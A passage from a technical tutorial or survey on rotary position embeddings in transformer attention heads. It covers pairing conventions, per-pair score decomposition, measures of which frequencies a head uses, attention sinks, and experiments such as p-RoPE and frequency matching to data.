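vLLM has a switch between the two ways of pairing coordinates, which it names after GPT-J (adjacent) and GPT-NeoX (half a head apart). Neither is better, because training can arrange the coordinates to suit either one. But the weights work only with the convention used in training, unless someone has reordered them to match the other.

When a model rotates only some of a head's coordinates, the layout varies. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) describes a common layout that rotates the first r coordinates and pairs coordinate i with coordinate i + r/2. Gemma 4 instead pairs coordinates across the whole head, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), so in a global head with 512 coordinates, the rotating ones are 0 to 63 and 256 to 319. Taking the first 128 would miss half of the rotating coordinates and include 64 that never rotate. Jonasson found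 that DeepSeek-V2-Lite puts its rotary coordinates last and pairs adjacent ones.

### Sliding windows and layers without rotation

In a layer with a sliding window, each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, and any key outside the window gets zero weight regardless of its score. If a head in such a layer ignores distant tokens, this isn't evidence that its frequencies suppress them. An induction head there can't reach an earlier occurrence beyond the window, and once the text is longer than the window, later tokens can't use the first token as an attention sink.

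Some models skip rotation in certain layers. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, reports that SmolLM3 skips it in every fourth layer and that Tiny Aya applies it only in sliding-window layers. If a head in an unrotated layer attends more to nearby tokens than to distant ones, that pattern must come from the causal mask or from position information that earlier layers added to the residual stream.

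Kimi K3 has no rotation in any layer. According to SGLang, order comes from its recurrent layers, which make up 69 of the 93 and use a method called Kimi Delta Attention. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that the November 2026 successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps these layers and replaces the other 24 with sparse attention, in which each query attends to at most 2,048 selected positions.

Inkling, a 2026 model from Thinking Machines, uses a learned form of relative attention instead of rotation, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Raschka notes in *inkling architecture benchmark notes* that every block also has short convolutions. These mix each token's vector with those of a few neighbors, so a model of this kind might record the previous token without a previous-token head.

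### Biases, normalization and shared keys

Qwen2.5, Alibaba's 2024 family, adds trained biases to its queries and keys, as Phi-1 does. If b is the query bias and c the key bias, every score contains the term

bᵀ R(−dθ) c

summed over the rotary pairs. It depends on the offset and not on the tokens, so it can give a head a purely positional preference, much like GPT-2's position-position term. An analysis that uses only the query and key matrices leaves it out.

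Many recent models normalize queries and keys before rotating them, dividing each vector by a number that depends on its length. Normalizing a query rescales all of its scores equally, which only makes attention sharper or flatter. Different keys are divided by different numbers, so normalizing them can change which key scores highest.

Several heads may also use the same keys. In Llama 3 8B, each group of four query heads shares one set of keys. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) lists 32 query heads for Gemma 4 31B, 16 key heads in its local layers and 4 in its global layers, so eight query heads share each global key head. Changing a key matrix changes every head in its group. If all four heads in a Llama 3 8B group favor the same tokens, their shared keys may be the reason, so the four results may not be independent.

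*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses one vector per entry as both key and value for all heads. It rotates the last 64 coordinates of this vector, so the values rotate too. To keep absolute position out of the output, the model rotates each head's output back by the query's position. What the head copies from a token then depends on how far away the token is, unlike in an ordinary rotary model. The model also compresses several tokens into one entry, so only its sliding-window branch scores earlier tokens individually.

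In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the last 20 of the 40 layers share long-range keys computed from the output of layer 20, so heads after that layer cannot contribute to those keys through K-composition.

### Start tokens

Many models expect a special token at the start of a text, and analysis tools differ in whether they add it. Without it, an ordinary word may become the attention sink, which changes a head's average attention at every offset. Adding the token also shifts the rest of the text by one position. This gives every later token a different position vector in GPT-2, while in a rotary model the offsets between those tokens stay the same. A comparison between two models should therefore treat the start token the same way in both.

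DeepSeek-V4 also gives each head a trained number that enters the softmax as if it were the score of an extra key. The weights on real tokens can then sum to less than one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to doesn't need a sink token.

### Settings in recent open models

The table gives the main settings for prominent open models of 2025 and 2026. The entries for Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3 come from *ArchSpace* (2026), which trained small models with these two designs. The entry for Google's Gemma 4 comes from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

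| Model and developer | What rotates | Other settings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (Google), local layers | All coordinates | Base 10,000; sliding windows; normalized queries and keys | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Gemma 4 (Google), global layers | Fastest 25% of pairs | Base 1,000,000; usually one layer in six; keys reused as values in the larger models | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
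| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 25% of coordinates | Base 10,000,000; one full-attention layer in four, the rest Gated DeltaNet | *ArchSpace* |
| OLMo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | All coordinates | Base 500,000; 4,096-token windows in three layers of four; normalized queries and keys | *ArchSpace* |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | Last 64 coordinates | Compressed, shared keys that also serve as values | *DeepSeek-V4* |
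| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI) | 50% of coordinates | | Khan and colleagues |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | Nothing in every fourth layer | | Raschka |
| Tiny Aya (Cohere), Trinity (Arcee) | Only sliding-window layers | No position encoding in global layers | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Nothing | Order comes from 69 recurrent layers | SGLang |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | Nothing | Learned relative attention | Hugging Face |

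Gated DeltaNet layers, like those in Kimi K3, carry a running summary of earlier tokens instead of applying a softmax to query-key scores. Three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5 are of this kind, so an analysis of attention scores covers only the remaining quarter.

### A different matrix for each offset

In GPT-2, one matrix W describes how a head compares any two residual-stream vectors. A rotary head needs a different one for each offset. Write Q and K for the head's query and key matrices and x for the normalized stream. Leaving aside biases and query-key normalization, the score before scaling is

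xₘᵀ W(d) xₙ, with W(d) = Qᵀ R(−d) K

where R(−d) turns every rotary pair back by its own angle θᵣd and leaves unrotated coordinates alone. Separating the cosines from the sines gives

W(d) = U + Σᵣ [cos(θᵣd) Cᵣ + sin(θᵣd) Sᵣ]

Here U comes from the unrotated coordinates, and Cᵣ and Sᵣ are fixed matrices for each pair. For a query (a, b) and a key (a′, b′), Cᵣ gives the dot product aa′ + bb′, and Sᵣ gives ab′ − ba′.

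At offset 0 the sines vanish and W(0) is QᵀK, the matrix that a GPT-2 analysis would use. In a rotary model, W(0) gives the correct score only when a token attends to itself, so Hengyu Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, compared it with the model's own scores only at that offset. In the earlier worked example, with q = (2, 1) and k = (1, 3), both the dot product and the sine part are 5, so the score is 5 cos d + 5 sin d. W(0) gives the score of 5 at offset 0, but it omits the sine part, which raises the score to 6.91 at offset 1 and makes the previous token score higher than the current one.

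Hengyu Li also trained small two-layer rotary models with a penalty that made QᵀK almost perfectly symmetric. A symmetric matrix gives the same score when two tokens swap places, so by itself it can't distinguish earlier from later. Previous-token heads still formed, with the same pattern of scores across offsets as in models without the penalty, because the Sᵣ matrices supplied the information about direction. The penalty delayed their formation by a factor of about 1.7. Someone who inspected only QᵀK in these models could wrongly conclude that the heads couldn't distinguish earlier tokens from later ones.

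For a previous-token head, the matrix to inspect is W(1). For a suspected content head, W(d) should change little over the distances at which its matches occur.

### Rebuilding the model's scores

The best protection against a wrong setting is to rebuild the model's own scores from the decomposition and compare them.

1. Run the model on a text and save one head's scores before the softmax, along with the normalized stream at the head's input.
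2. Compute the queries and keys from the weights, including any biases and normalization.
3. For every query and key, add up the contributions of the rotary pairs and the unrotated coordinates, then apply the model's scaling.
4. Compare the results with the saved scores at many offsets, including long ones.

The saved scores must come from the model's original code, or the same mistake could appear in both the saved and rebuilt scores. With the correct settings, Hengyu Li's rebuilt scores agreed with the model's to about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. In bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, they agreed to about one part in a hundred. An error that large can hide a small mistake in the settings, so it is better to run the check in 32-bit arithmetic even if the main analysis uses bf16.

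For example, suppose the model pairs coordinates half a head apart, but the analyst wrongly pairs adjacent ones. In a head with four coordinates and a base of 10,000, the two pairs have frequencies 1 and 0.01. Let the query be (2, 2, 1, 0) and the key (1, 1, 3, 0).

| Offset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 7.00 | 8.91 | 4.47 | −2.25 | −5.05 |
| Score with wrong pairing | 7.00 | 5.16 | 1.33 | −0.96 | 0.38 |

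The two agree exactly at offset 0, where nothing has rotated. At offset 1 they differ by almost 4, and the wrong scores are highest for the current token instead of the previous one. The wrong scores still depend only on the offset, so shifting both tokens by the same amount wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Other mistakes leave different patterns of error.

- If the scores disagree even at offset 0, the likely causes are a missing bias, a missing normalization or the wrong shared key head.
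- If they agree at short offsets and drift apart at longer ones, the base is probably wrong or the analysis has missed a rescaling of the frequencies.
- If they differ by the same factor everywhere, the analysis has left out a scaling constant, such as YaRN's.

Summary statistics are much less sensitive to a wrong pairing, so they can look reasonable even when the pairing is wrong. Hengyu Li tested whether features based on rotation could explain a link between a statistic of QᵀK and previous-token attention in two Pythia models. With the correct pairs, the features accounted for 61% of the link in one model and 38% in the other. With randomly shuffled pairs, they still accounted for 31 to 38% on average.

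The comparison won't reveal a missing start token, because the saved and rebuilt scores come from the same text. Checking for one requires looking at the list of tokens the model received.

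## Measuring which rotary frequencies a head uses

Once the rebuilt scores match the model's own, an analyst can write each attention score as a sum with one term per rotary pair. The term for pair r is called its contribution, cᵣ = Aᵣ cos(θᵣd + φᵣ). A head has dozens of these terms for every query and key, so researchers summarize each rotary pair with one number. They use several methods, which can rank the same head's rotary pairs very differently.

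### Query and key norms

The simplest measure is the average length, or norm, of the two coordinates that make up each pair:

mean of |qᵣ| over queries, and mean of |kᵣ| over keys

Barbero and colleagues justify this measure with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which |cᵣ| is at most |qᵣ| |kᵣ|, the amplitude Aᵣ, at every offset. A pair therefore can't matter much if its queries and keys are always short, but it might if they are long.

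Barbero and colleagues measured these norms in Gemma 7B on ten Shakespeare quotations. Each head in the model has 256 coordinates, which form 128 pairs. In every layer, the norms averaged over the 16 heads were largest for the slowest pairs. Fast pairs had noticeable norms mainly in the first and last layers. In the first layer, heads 5 and 8 had unusually large norms for the fast pairs, especially in their keys. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one.

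The profile hardly changed on Italian, Chinese, Python code or arithmetic. The model doesn't rotate the values, and they showed no such pattern, which suggests that rotation causes it. Llama 3.1 8B also has larger norms in its slower pairs, starting at about pair 40 of 64. That pair has a wavelength of about 23,000 tokens, because Llama uses a base of 500,000. In Gemma 7B, the large norms start at a wavelength of about 10,000 tokens.

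When several heads share their keys, only their query norms can distinguish them. Barbero and colleagues plotted the queries of four such heads in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. One head, which attends to the current token, used the fast pairs much more than the others did.

The product of the norms is an upper bound, and actual scores can fall well below it. Barbero and colleagues compared some scores with the bound for the whole head in two first-layer heads of Gemma 7B. In head 5, the current token's score reached 70 to 81% of the bound on six tokens of an example text, while in head 8 the previous token's score reached only 18 to 45%.

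A frequency profile also has to follow the model's convention for pairing coordinates. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) examines four models that pair coordinates half the head dimension apart, so it works out the frequency order before selecting fast or slow coordinates.

### Score-level energy

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, start from the score instead of the norms. They write a pair's contribution as

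c = a cos(θd) + b sin(θd), with a = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ and b = q₁k₂ − q₂k₁

and define the pair's energy as the average of a² + b² over texts and over pairs of tokens. Dividing each energy by the total for the head gives a spectrum that sums to one.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the spectrum was nearly uniform when the weights were random. After training, most of the energy was in a limited range of low frequencies. This spectrum was almost the same on Alpaca (instructions) as on GSM8K (math word problems). Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learns which frequencies to use and stores this in its query and key weights. Qwen2.5's query and key biases are the same for every text and could account for some of this stability. But Llama-2-7B has no such biases, and its trained spectrum was similarly stable.

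Although Wu and colleagues present energy as an alternative to norms, the two contain almost the same information. Multiplying out the squares gives

a² + b² = q₁²k₁² + q₂²k₂² + q₁²k₂² + q₂²k₁² = (q₁² + q₂²)(k₁² + k₂²) = |q|² |k|²

because the cross terms 2q₁k₁q₂k₂ and −2q₁k₂q₂k₁ cancel. The energy is therefore the average squared amplitude A². In the earlier example with q = (2, 1) and k = (1, 3), it is 50. Energy does improve on separate averages in one respect, because it multiplies the lengths for each query and key before averaging. It therefore registers whether long queries occur together with long keys. Squaring also gives more weight to the largest pairs.

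Wu and colleagues sometimes reduce the spectrum to a single effective frequency, the energy-weighted geometric mean of all the frequencies. This can hide how a head's energy is distributed. For example, if a head with 128 coordinates and a base of 10,000 has half its energy in its fastest pair and half in its slowest, its effective wavelength is about 585 tokens, even though the head has no energy at that wavelength.

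### A pair with 99.8% of the energy and no effect

If a pair adds the same amount to every key's score, that contribution cancels in the softmax. Neither norm nor energy shows whether a pair's contribution varies across keys.

Consider a head with two pairs. The slow pair has frequency 0.0001, and its query and all its keys are (10, 0). The fast pair has frequency 1, a query of (2, 0) and keys of length 2 that all point one radian ahead of the query. The fast pair contributes 4 cos(d − 1) to the score, which peaks at the previous token (d = 1). The two pairs' contributions to the scores of four keys, before dividing by the square root of the head's size, are as follows.

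| Offset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow pair | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Fast pair | 2.16 | 4.00 | 2.16 | −1.66 |
| Attention weight | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The slow pair has an energy of 10,000 and the fast pair 16, so the slow pair accounts for 99.8% of the total. But removing the slow pair leaves all four attention weights unchanged, while removing the fast pair makes each of them 0.25. Someone who looked only at the norms or the energy would wrongly conclude that this previous-token head uses low frequencies almost exclusively.

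The profiles of Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B show that training makes queries and keys long in the slow pairs, but they don't show how much of the resulting contribution distinguishes one key from another.

### Variation across keys

A better guide to a pair's influence is how much its contribution varies across the keys available to one query. In the example above, the standard deviation across the four keys is 2.06 for the fast pair and almost zero for the slow one.

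Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, applied this idea to heads that attend at a fixed short distance, meaning heads that give on average at least 10% of their attention to one offset below five. For several such heads in Qwen2.5-7B, they fixed the query at position 100 and plotted each pair's contribution for every key up to that position. Judging by eye, they found more variation in the fastest 42 of the 64 pairs than in the slowest 22.

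The result depends on the length of the text. Qwen2.5-7B has a base of 1,000,000, so each of its slowest 22 pairs takes at least 54,000 tokens to make a full turn. Over 100 tokens, each of these pairs turns less than one degree, so rotation could not have made their contributions vary in this plot, although it could in a text of 30,000 tokens. An analyst should therefore measure variation over the distances the question is about.

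A pair can also vary without affecting attention. Two pairs may vary strongly in opposite directions and cancel each other out, or a pair may vary only among keys whose total scores are too low to get any attention.

A pair's contribution can also vary widely without being useful. The fastest pair's contribution varies just as much among keys 3,000 tokens away as among the nearest ones. In *WavePrune*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) set each pair's contribution to zero beyond an offset of one wavelength, without retraining the model. This raised the score on HELMET, a benchmark for long texts, in four of the five models they tested, including Qwen3-8B, where it rose from 35.7 to 40.0. Cutting the contributions off at much shorter distances lowered the score considerably. A pair's contributions can therefore improve the model's performance at short range and harm it at long range, and a single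 figure for the pair would hide this difference.

A profile can also be computed from the weights alone, without any text. Hengyu Li calculated what fraction of a head's rotary weights is directional, meaning that it treats a key before the query differently from one after it. Across the heads of two Pythia models and a Llama model, this fraction correlated with attention to the previous token at 0.42 to 0.53. However, the calculation can include directions that seldom occur in the residual stream when the model runs.

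### Removing pairs and leaving them unrotated

Changing a pair and recomputing the attention weights avoids the cancellation problem. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) defines a RoPE Frequency Importance Score that measures how much the whole set of a head's attention weights changes when one pair's contribution is subtracted from all of the head's attention scores and the other contributions are kept fixed. In the two layers the paper shows as examples, a band of fairly low frequencies stood out.

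If the key at n had weight wₙ and the pair contributed cₙ to its scaled score, the weight without the pair is

wₙ′ = wₙ e^(−cₙ) / Σⱼ wⱼ e^(−cⱼ)

Adding a constant to every cₙ leaves this unchanged, as it should. When the contributions are small, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, is about half the variance of cₙ, with each key weighted by its attention. This weighted variance improves on the variation measure because keys that get no attention no longer count.

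Removing a pair sets its contribution to zero, which tests whether the head needs the pair at all. To test whether the head needs the pair to rotate, we can leave it unrotated, so that its contribution stays at a, its value at offset 0, for every offset. Suppose a slow pair contributes 8 for keys that match the query's token and 0 for all others. Leaving it unrotated changes almost nothing within a short text, but removing it eliminates the advantage it gives matching keys.

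Cheng and colleagues divided the 64 frequencies into fast, medium and slow bands. In each test, they left six dimension pairs from one band unrotated and measured how much attention remained at each head's preferred offset. Attention there fell most when the pairs came from the fast band. Changing several pairs together helps because the remaining pairs can compensate for the loss of just one. However, the choice of six is somewhat arbitrary, and the model was never trained with a mix of rotated and unrotated pairs.

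*EliteKV* (2025), a method for reducing the memory used by stored keys and values, instead selects pairs one at a time. It starts with no pairs rotated and repeatedly adds the pair whose rotation brings a head's scores closest to the originals. If two pairs affect the scores in similar ways, adding the second improves the match little once the first is rotated. The method uses the altered scores only for this comparison and passes the model's original attention on to later layers, so changes in one head don't affect the measurements in another.

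### Positional and symbolic scores

The measures so far rank pairs by influence but don't show whether a head attends to particular tokens or particular positions. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) address this in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* by rearranging the input. Let L(x, n) be the attention score that a fixed query would give to token vector x at position n.

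- A head acts positionally on a text if L(x, n) stays the same when any other of the text's earlier tokens takes the place of x at position n.
- A head acts symbolically on a text if L(x, n) stays the same when x moves to any other earlier position.

These definitions correspond to positional heads and content heads, but they apply to one query in one text. A head without positional encoding always acts symbolically, because its score doesn't depend on n. A rotary head acts positionally whenever all its keys are identical before rotation.

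Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can behave in both ways only if it gives all the earlier tokens the same score. Their theorem also covers heads that come close to both. Let Δ_pos be the average squared change in score from replacing the token at a position, and Δ_sym the average squared change from moving a token to another position. Then

variance of the scores ≤ Δ_pos + Δ_sym

The proof compares the scores of two tokens, x at position 1 and y at position 2. Replacing x with y at position 1 and then moving y to position 2 changes the first score into the second. The replacement contributes to Δ_pos and the move to Δ_sym. If both changes are always small, any two scores must be close, so the head spreads its attention almost evenly over these tokens.

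To measure real heads, Urrutia and colleagues divide the text into blocks and average the attention weights in each. They then swap two blocks and run the model again. Let (u, v) be the average weights at the two places before the swap and (u′, v′) those at the same places afterwards.

positional score = cosine similarity of (u′, v′) and (u, v)

symbolic score = cosine similarity of (u′, v′) and (v, u)

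Each final score is a weighted average over many swaps, in which swaps between blocks with very different attention count more.

For example, suppose two blocks have average attention weights of 0.08 and 0.02. If the weights move with the text when the blocks swap, they become 0.02 and 0.08, which gives a symbolic score of 1 and a positional score of 0.47. With starting weights of 0.051 and 0.049, both scores would be above 0.99 whether the weights moved with the text or stayed at their positions. How low the score can go depends on how unevenly the head attended before the swap, so a positional score of 0.47 doesn't mean that the head is half positional.

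Urrutia and colleagues tested models on prompts with 256 name-color pairs, such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's color. They treated each pair as one block and swapped nine evenly spaced blocks with one another.

In Gemma 2 2B, early heads tended to have high positional scores and late heads high symbolic scores. Across the model's 208 heads, the two scores were negatively correlated. The scores also depended on the question. Symbolic behavior was more common when the answer was in the first block, but this gradually reversed as the answer moved towards the end of the list. In two Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen2 models, symbolic behavior was also more common when the question was about the first block. A head's scores on a single prompt therefore don't show that it is always positional or always symbolic.

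The same method can score each rotary pair by treating its contributions as if they were a complete head. In Gemma 2, slow pairs mostly had high symbolic scores, and moderately fast pairs mostly had high positional scores. The fastest pairs often scored high on both, which by the theorem means nearly uniform attention.

The block averages may partly explain the result for the fastest pairs. A sentence like "Alice likes the color Red" is about six tokens long, and the fastest pair completes a turn in 6.3 tokens. Averaging over the block therefore removes most of that pair's variation, even if the pair strongly distinguishes neighboring tokens. A pair's scores also don't show how much it matters to the head. A pair with very small contributions produces nearly uniform attention by itself, so it scores high on both measures. Urrutia and colleagues therefore also looked at the norms to explain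 the overall scores of one Gemma 2 head.

The design has two further limits. Swapping text changes the residual stream of later tokens, so the head's keys don't simply trade places as they do in the definitions. The scores also use only the last token's attention to the list of names and colors. This test therefore can't identify a previous-token head, which would attend to the word just before the last token, outside the swapped blocks.

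### Attention sinks and the choice of measure

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B in which a token that follows an apostrophe attends to the apostrophe, while all other tokens attend to the start token. One slow pair, number 118 counting from zero, largely creates the attention to the start token. In this pair, ordinary tokens have a query of about (−4.1, 11.3) and a key of about (11.2, −3.5), which together contribute −85.5 to the attention score before scaling. The start token's key is about (−2.5, 1.3), so the same query contributes +24.9. After division by 16, the square root of the head's size, the difference is 6.9. This pair alone therefore multiplies the start token's weight by about 1,000 relative to any ordinary token, but it hardly distinguishes ordinary tokens from one another at short distances.

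The pair has a large norm and energy because ordinary keys have a length of 11.7 in it, compared with only 2.8 for the start token's key. Leaving the start token out of the average would therefore not reveal that the pair mainly serves the sink, but variation across keys does. With 100 keys, the standard deviation of the unscaled contribution is about 11 with the start token and close to zero without it. Removing the pair would greatly weaken the sink, but leaving it unrotated would change little in a short text because it turns so slowly.

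Sinks affect the positional and symbolic scores differently. If a head gives 99% of its attention to a start token outside the swapped blocks, the scores come entirely from the remaining 1%. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the weights, so the head can still score close to 1.

Cheng and colleagues leave out the first four positions when they measure attention at a fixed offset. This doesn't always exclude every sink, since one can also form later, as at the first line break in Phi-1. It is safer to find the sinks in the attention weights first. Excluding them changes what is measured, because a pair that only controls the sink can still determine how much attention the head gives to the rest of the text.

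| Question | Measure to use | Precaution against sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Which pairs are too weak to matter? | Norms or energy | Report sink keys and ordinary keys separately |
| Which pairs distinguish between keys? | Variation of the contribution across keys | Calculate it with and without the sinks |
| Which pairs does the attention pattern need? | Removing pairs | Also compare the weights after excluding sinks and rescaling the rest to sum to one |
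| Does the pattern need those pairs to rotate? | Leaving pairs unrotated | Make the same comparison |
| Does the head follow tokens or places in this text? | Positional and symbolic scores | Report the total attention on the swapped blocks |

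## Deciding whether a frequency carries position or content

The measures above can show that a head depends on a rotary pair, but most don't show what the pair contributes. A common view is that fast pairs carry position and slow pairs carry content. This view replaced an older explanation of why rotary embeddings work, and several 2026 studies challenge it.

### Does attention decay with distance?

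Su and colleagues defended their choice of frequencies by arguing that attention scores tend to shrink as two tokens move apart. This is true if all queries and keys are the same constant vector. For example, in a head with 64 pairs and a base of 10,000, where each pair contributes 1 at offset 0, the total falls from 64 at offset 0 to 42.8 at offset 10 and 10.2 at offset 1,000 because more pairs have rotated out of alignment.

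Barbero and colleagues object that queries and keys in real models rarely line up like this. If every key pointed the opposite way, each contribution would change sign, and the score would rise with distance, from −64 to −42.8 to −10.2. They also prove that if the coordinates of queries and keys are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the expected score is zero at every offset. Rotating such a vector doesn't change its distribution, so the expected score doesn't depend on distance.

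Their other proof shows that for any nonzero query and any offset s, there is a key whose score peaks at exactly s. To construct it, rotate each pair of the query by the angle θᵣs and use the result as the key. The score at offset d is then

Σᵣ |qᵣ|² cos(θᵣ(d − s))

which is highest at d = s, where every cosine equals 1.

The result about random vectors is fairly weak evidence, because trained queries and keys aren't random. The constructed key is more informative because it shows that rotation allows a score to fall with distance, rise with distance or peak at a chosen offset, depending on the phases the head has learned. ALiBi builds a preference for nearby tokens into the architecture, but in a rotary model an analyst has to measure whether a given head has one.

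### Fast pairs for position, slow pairs for content

Barbero and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on how sensitive each pair is to small changes in distance. Inserting one word between two tokens greatly changes the fastest pair's contribution to their score. That makes this pair unreliable for matching content but good at telling neighboring positions apart. A slow pair's contribution hardly changes, so the two tokens still match.

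The norms in Gemma 7B fit this account, since the heads that attend by position rely on fast pairs and most other heads have their largest norms in slow ones. The apostrophe head described above appears to use both kinds of pair. A slow pair produces its attention sink, and Barbero and colleagues believe that it also uses fast pairs to detect an apostrophe directly before the query.

However, even a slow pair eventually rotates. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotary pair can't reliably attend to a chosen token if the text is long enough. To receive more than half of the attention, the token must have the highest score. But over a long enough text, any key's score is positive at some distances and negative at others, so reordering the tokens can place the chosen token where its score is negative and another token where its score is positive.

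The proof covers only one pair and doesn't give the required text length. In a head with 128 coordinates and a base of 10,000, the slowest pair makes a quarter turn in about 13,600 tokens, which reduces the contribution of a perfect match to zero. With a base of 500,000, the quarter turn takes about 640,000 tokens. Barbero and colleagues suggest that this is why a larger base helps with long texts.

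### The p-RoPE experiment

If slow pairs are useful because they hardly rotate, a model should do at least as well when they don't rotate at all. To test this, Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the pairs. They trained the models separately on English Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. Each run lasted 10,000 steps of 512 sequences, each 8,192 tokens long. The table gives perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better.

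| Position encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs rotated, base 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| All pairs rotated, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| Slowest quarter unrotated | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Fastest quarter unrotated | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Ordinary partial rotation | 4.4537 | 6.4562 |
| Only the fastest quarter rotated | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| No positional encoding (NoPE) | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |

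Leaving the slowest quarter of frequencies unrotated lowered perplexity on Wikipedia by about 0.5%, which is a drop of 0.005 in loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity). Barbero and colleagues report a single figure for each design, without its variation between training runs. When Karypis and colleagues trained a smaller rotary model with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.001, so the gain on Wikipedia could be real. This comparison is rough because the models and training text were different. On FlanV2 the gain was about 0.0001, which is negligible.

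The gain also isn't unique to slow pairs. Leaving the fastest quarter of pairs unrotated slightly improved the Wikipedia result, although it made the FlanV2 result worse. A model can apparently manage without rotating these pairs, which all have wavelengths below about 63 tokens.

Later comparisons found similarly small effects. Karypis and colleagues left the slowest quarter unrotated in models of five sizes and found a slight improvement in all but the smallest. At 217 million parameters, the loss fell by only 0.0006. In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that partial rotation lowered the training loss by 0.006 to 0.012 in four models, but average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose in two and fell in two.

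The larger differences in Barbero and colleagues' results are more informative. Compared with ordinary rotation, the loss on Wikipedia was 0.085 higher without any positional encoding and 0.015 higher with only the fastest quarter rotated. Rotating only the fastest quarter leaves out wavelengths above about 63 tokens, so the model must benefit from rotation at some of those longer wavelengths. Khan and colleagues found that rotating 10% of the coordinates is nearly enough, which is consistent with this if their rotating pairs covered the whole range of frequencies, as they do in ordinary partial rotation.

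The slowest quarter of the pairs have wavelengths of about 6,300 tokens or more, so they turn at most 1.3 times in these models' context. The experiment shows that a model doesn't need these pairs to rotate, but not that it uses them for content, because the result would be much the same if the pairs did very little.

### Matching frequencies to the data

Wu and colleagues argue that a pair that turns slowly still encodes distance, only more gradually than a fast one. In their account, training favors the frequencies that fit the distances over which tokens in the data depend on each other. A fast pair separates nearby positions better than a slow one, but it starts to repeat after a shorter distance.

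To make this precise, they define the contrast between offset d and offset 0 as 1 − cos(θd). It grows until the pair has made half a turn and then shrinks again. Suppose the dependencies that matter for a task all lie within W tokens, and let U(θ) be the average contrast over them:

U(θ) = average of [1 − cos(θd)]

Wu and colleagues require the contrast to keep growing with distance all the way to W, which means that θW can be at most π. The derivative of U is

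U′(θ) = average of [d sin(θd)]

If θ is below π/W, then θd lies between 0 and π for every distance that matters, so every sine is positive and U is still rising. The best permitted frequency is therefore the highest one:

θ* = π/W

Its wavelength is 2W, so a task with dependencies up to 500 tokens apart would favor a pair that completes a turn in 1,000.

The result depends heavily on the requirement that the contrast never shrink within W. Suppose the strength of the dependency falls in a straight line from its maximum at distance 0 to zero at distance W. The average contrast is then

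U(θ) = 1 − 2(1 − cos θW)/(θW)²

Without the requirement, the best frequency would be 2π/W, twice as high. The theory therefore needs experiments to show that training respects this limit.

Wu and colleagues tested the prediction on sequences of 4,096 numbers, divided into blocks. All the numbers in a block share a hidden value of +1 or −1, with random noise added to each. The task was always to reproduce the number 16 positions back, and only the block length B changed, from 32 to 2,048. In this data, the dependency falls linearly with distance and reaches zero at distance B. They trained small networks with two attention layers and measured the effective frequency in the second layer, using the energy-weighted average described above. The frequency closely followed 3.02/B, and the constant 3.02 is much nearer to π than to 2π.

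The match is striking, but the number to reproduce is always 16 positions back, so a head that located it exactly could use the same frequencies for every block length. The networks trained for only 200 steps and may have learned instead to average over many numbers from the same block. If so, the result shows which frequencies a network uses when it relies on the whole block, and might change with longer training.

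Two other experiments gave similar results. Wu and colleagues trained 12-layer models on generated math word problems with 2, 5 or 10 operations. Problems with more operations are longer, so their solutions depend on more distant text, and the models used lower frequencies for them. Wang and colleagues trained a single head to decide whether a marked token lay within a window at a given distance. As they widened the window from 1 token to 512, the head shifted to lower-frequency pairs.

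Ordinary language contains dependencies of many lengths, from word pairs to references across whole documents. Wu and colleagues therefore expect a language model to use a range of frequencies, with no single best one. This makes their theory harder to test in a language model than in the block experiment.

### Consequences for position interpolation

The theory makes a clearer prediction about position interpolation, the simple uniform rescaling mentioned earlier. With a factor of α, the rotation at distance d becomes

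(θ/α)d = θ(d/α)

With interpolation by a factor of 2, a token 2,000 positions away therefore produces the same rotation as one 1,000 positions away did before. Each pair covers twice the distance before it repeats, but the rotation between nearby positions is half as large. According to Wu and colleagues, this should work when the dependencies in a longer text are stretched in the same proportion. The best frequency for a span of αW is π/(αW), and interpolation changes π/W to this value.

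They illustrated this with a small network trained on lists of eight items and their labels. In training, the correct answer was always near the middle of the list, which was also a fixed distance from the query. On lists of 16, the unmodified network still attended at the old distance, while interpolation with a factor of 2 moved its attention to the middle. Interpolation therefore helps if the task is to find the middle and hurts if the task is to look back a fixed distance.

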